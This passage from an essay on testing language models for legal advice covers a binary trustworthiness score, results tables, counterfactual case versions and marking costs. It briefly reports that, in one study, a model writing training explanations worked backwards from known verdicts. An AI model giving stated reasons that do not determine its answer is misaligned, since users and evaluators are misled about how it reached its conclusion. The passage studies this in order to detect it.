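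τ = (1 − h) × z₁ × z₂ × z₃

Here h is 1 if there is a hard failure, and each z is 1 if the answer satisfies that dimension. The researchers leave out any dimension that does not apply, such as the legal conclusion when the right response was to decline. Every value is 0 or 1, so the product equals the minimum. Binary values solve the problem of units because each dimension becomes a yes or no about the same answer.

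Liang and colleagues then tested one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with more and more safeguards around it.

| Safeguards | Accurate (%) | Trustworthy (%) | Hard failure (%) | Right kind of response (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 58.7 | 20.7 | 68.3 |
| Check that the law applies | 83.0 | 65.7 | 15.7 | 68.7 |
| Build the answer from selected evidence | 83.7 | 72.0 | 11.7 | 69.0 |
| Check claims against the evidence | 83.7 | 78.0 | 8.0 | 69.0 |
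| Choose whether to answer | 84.0 | 82.3 | 5.7 | 88.7 |

Without safeguards, 247 of the 300 answers were accurate but only 176 were trustworthy, so at least 71 accurate answers were not trustworthy. The test also found fewer hard failures in the fourth version than in the third, a difference that accuracy alone could not show.

In the fourth version in the table, 78.0% of the answers were rated trustworthy, but only 69.0% were the right kind of response. At least 27 answers were therefore rated trustworthy despite being the wrong kind of response, for example because the system should have asked a question instead of answering. The marking of decision safety was evidently more lenient than that of the last column, and the published definitions do not explain how. The best version scored 82.3%, but its margin of error runs from 77.6% to 86.2%, so a cautious buyer who requires at least 80%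 would still reject it.

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, scored GPT-5.4's predicted outcomes and its reasoning on the same freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model received the facts of each case and had to argue it and predict whether the state had violated the right. Three senior law students compared the model's reasoning with the Court's and scored how thorough each step was, from 1 to 5.

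| Instructions to the model | Thoroughness, students (1–5) | Correct outcome (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance on reasoning | 3.95 | 82 |
| The steps, written by a legal expert | 4.45 | 77 |
| The Court's own guide | 4.22 | 77 |

Better reasoning did not come with more correct outcomes. But with only 22 cases, accuracies of 82% and 77% differ by one case, and always predicting a violation would also have been right in 77%. The sample is too small to show how reasoning and accuracy are related. In this sample, outcome accuracy was nearly useless for choosing between the instructions, while the marks for reasoning distinguished them. Raina and colleagues also found that three model judges agreed with one another but only weakly with the students.

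Neither study tests fairness, so neither covers all of Hu and colleagues' trustworthiness dimension. A test could measure fairness by using altered versions of each case, as JudiFair does. It could also check that the answer changes when a decisive fact does. For *JPO* (2026), a paper on training models to predict criminal judgments, legal specialists changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 cases to see whether the prediction changed too.

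Changing the decisive fact also tests reasoning. *JPO* used a stronger model that had been given the verdicts to write explanations for training, and early on that model worked backwards from the verdict. A marker might accept such an explanation, but a model whose stated reasons do not determine its answer is likely to give the same answer after the decisive fact has changed.

A same-case test could combine these methods. Each matter would have four versions. For a case like Sadnan Khan's, they might be:

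| Version | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The original, with notice three days before six months | The answer is that he cannot claim, because of the date of notice |
| The same facts with a woman's name | The answer stays the same |
| The same facts in a confused worker's own words | The answer stays the same, or the model asks for a missing date |
| Notice one week later | The answer changes, because the minimum period no longer prevents a claim |

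With 200 matters and five runs of every version, as in Rabanser and colleagues' study, one model would produce 4,000 answers. The test maker would publish the share of matters in which the model met each standard (accuracy, sound reasoning and trustworthiness) and the share in which it met all three. Developers could use the separate shares to see where the model fails, and firms could use the combined share to see how often it does the whole job successfully.

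Earlier studies give a rough idea of the time and money required. Each PLawBench question took three hours of expert time. The lawyers in Lee and colleagues' study cost about $187 an hour, or $27 per marking. Pires and colleagues spent between $4.43 and $5.91 to have one model judge mark one model's answers to 74 questions, or six to eight cents an answer.

| Work | Amount | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
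| Writing 200 matters | 600 hours | $112,000, once |
| Two lawyers marking every answer | 8,000 markings | $216,000 per model |
| Two lawyers marking one answer per matter | 400 markings | $10,800 per model |
| One model judge marking every answer | 4,000 markings | $240 to $320 per model |

The altered versions would increase writing costs, and lawyers' pay varies widely between countries. Still, the table suggests a practical way to divide the work. A program or model judge can check whether the conclusion changes between runs and versions, because that only requires comparing answers. Lawyers can mark the reasoning and look for serious errors in a sample, and their marks also show how far to trust the model judge on the rest.

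The design has limits that more funding would not easily remove. The 4,000 answers come from only 200 matters, so the margin of error around a pass rate of 80% is about 5.5 points. The line between serious and minor errors is a value judgment, as weights are, but lawyers can debate it case by case. If the same lawyer marks all three dimensions, a good first impression may raise every mark, so a different lawyer should mark each one.

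The matters would also cover only one area of one country's law. A translated version of Khan's case would be useless in a country with a different minimum period or none. Shi and colleagues accepted the same limit when they restricted PLawBench to Chinese law to keep it realistic. Testers in different countries could use the same four-version design, yes-or-no marking and repeat runs, but local lawyers would have to write the matters and decide which facts should change the answer.
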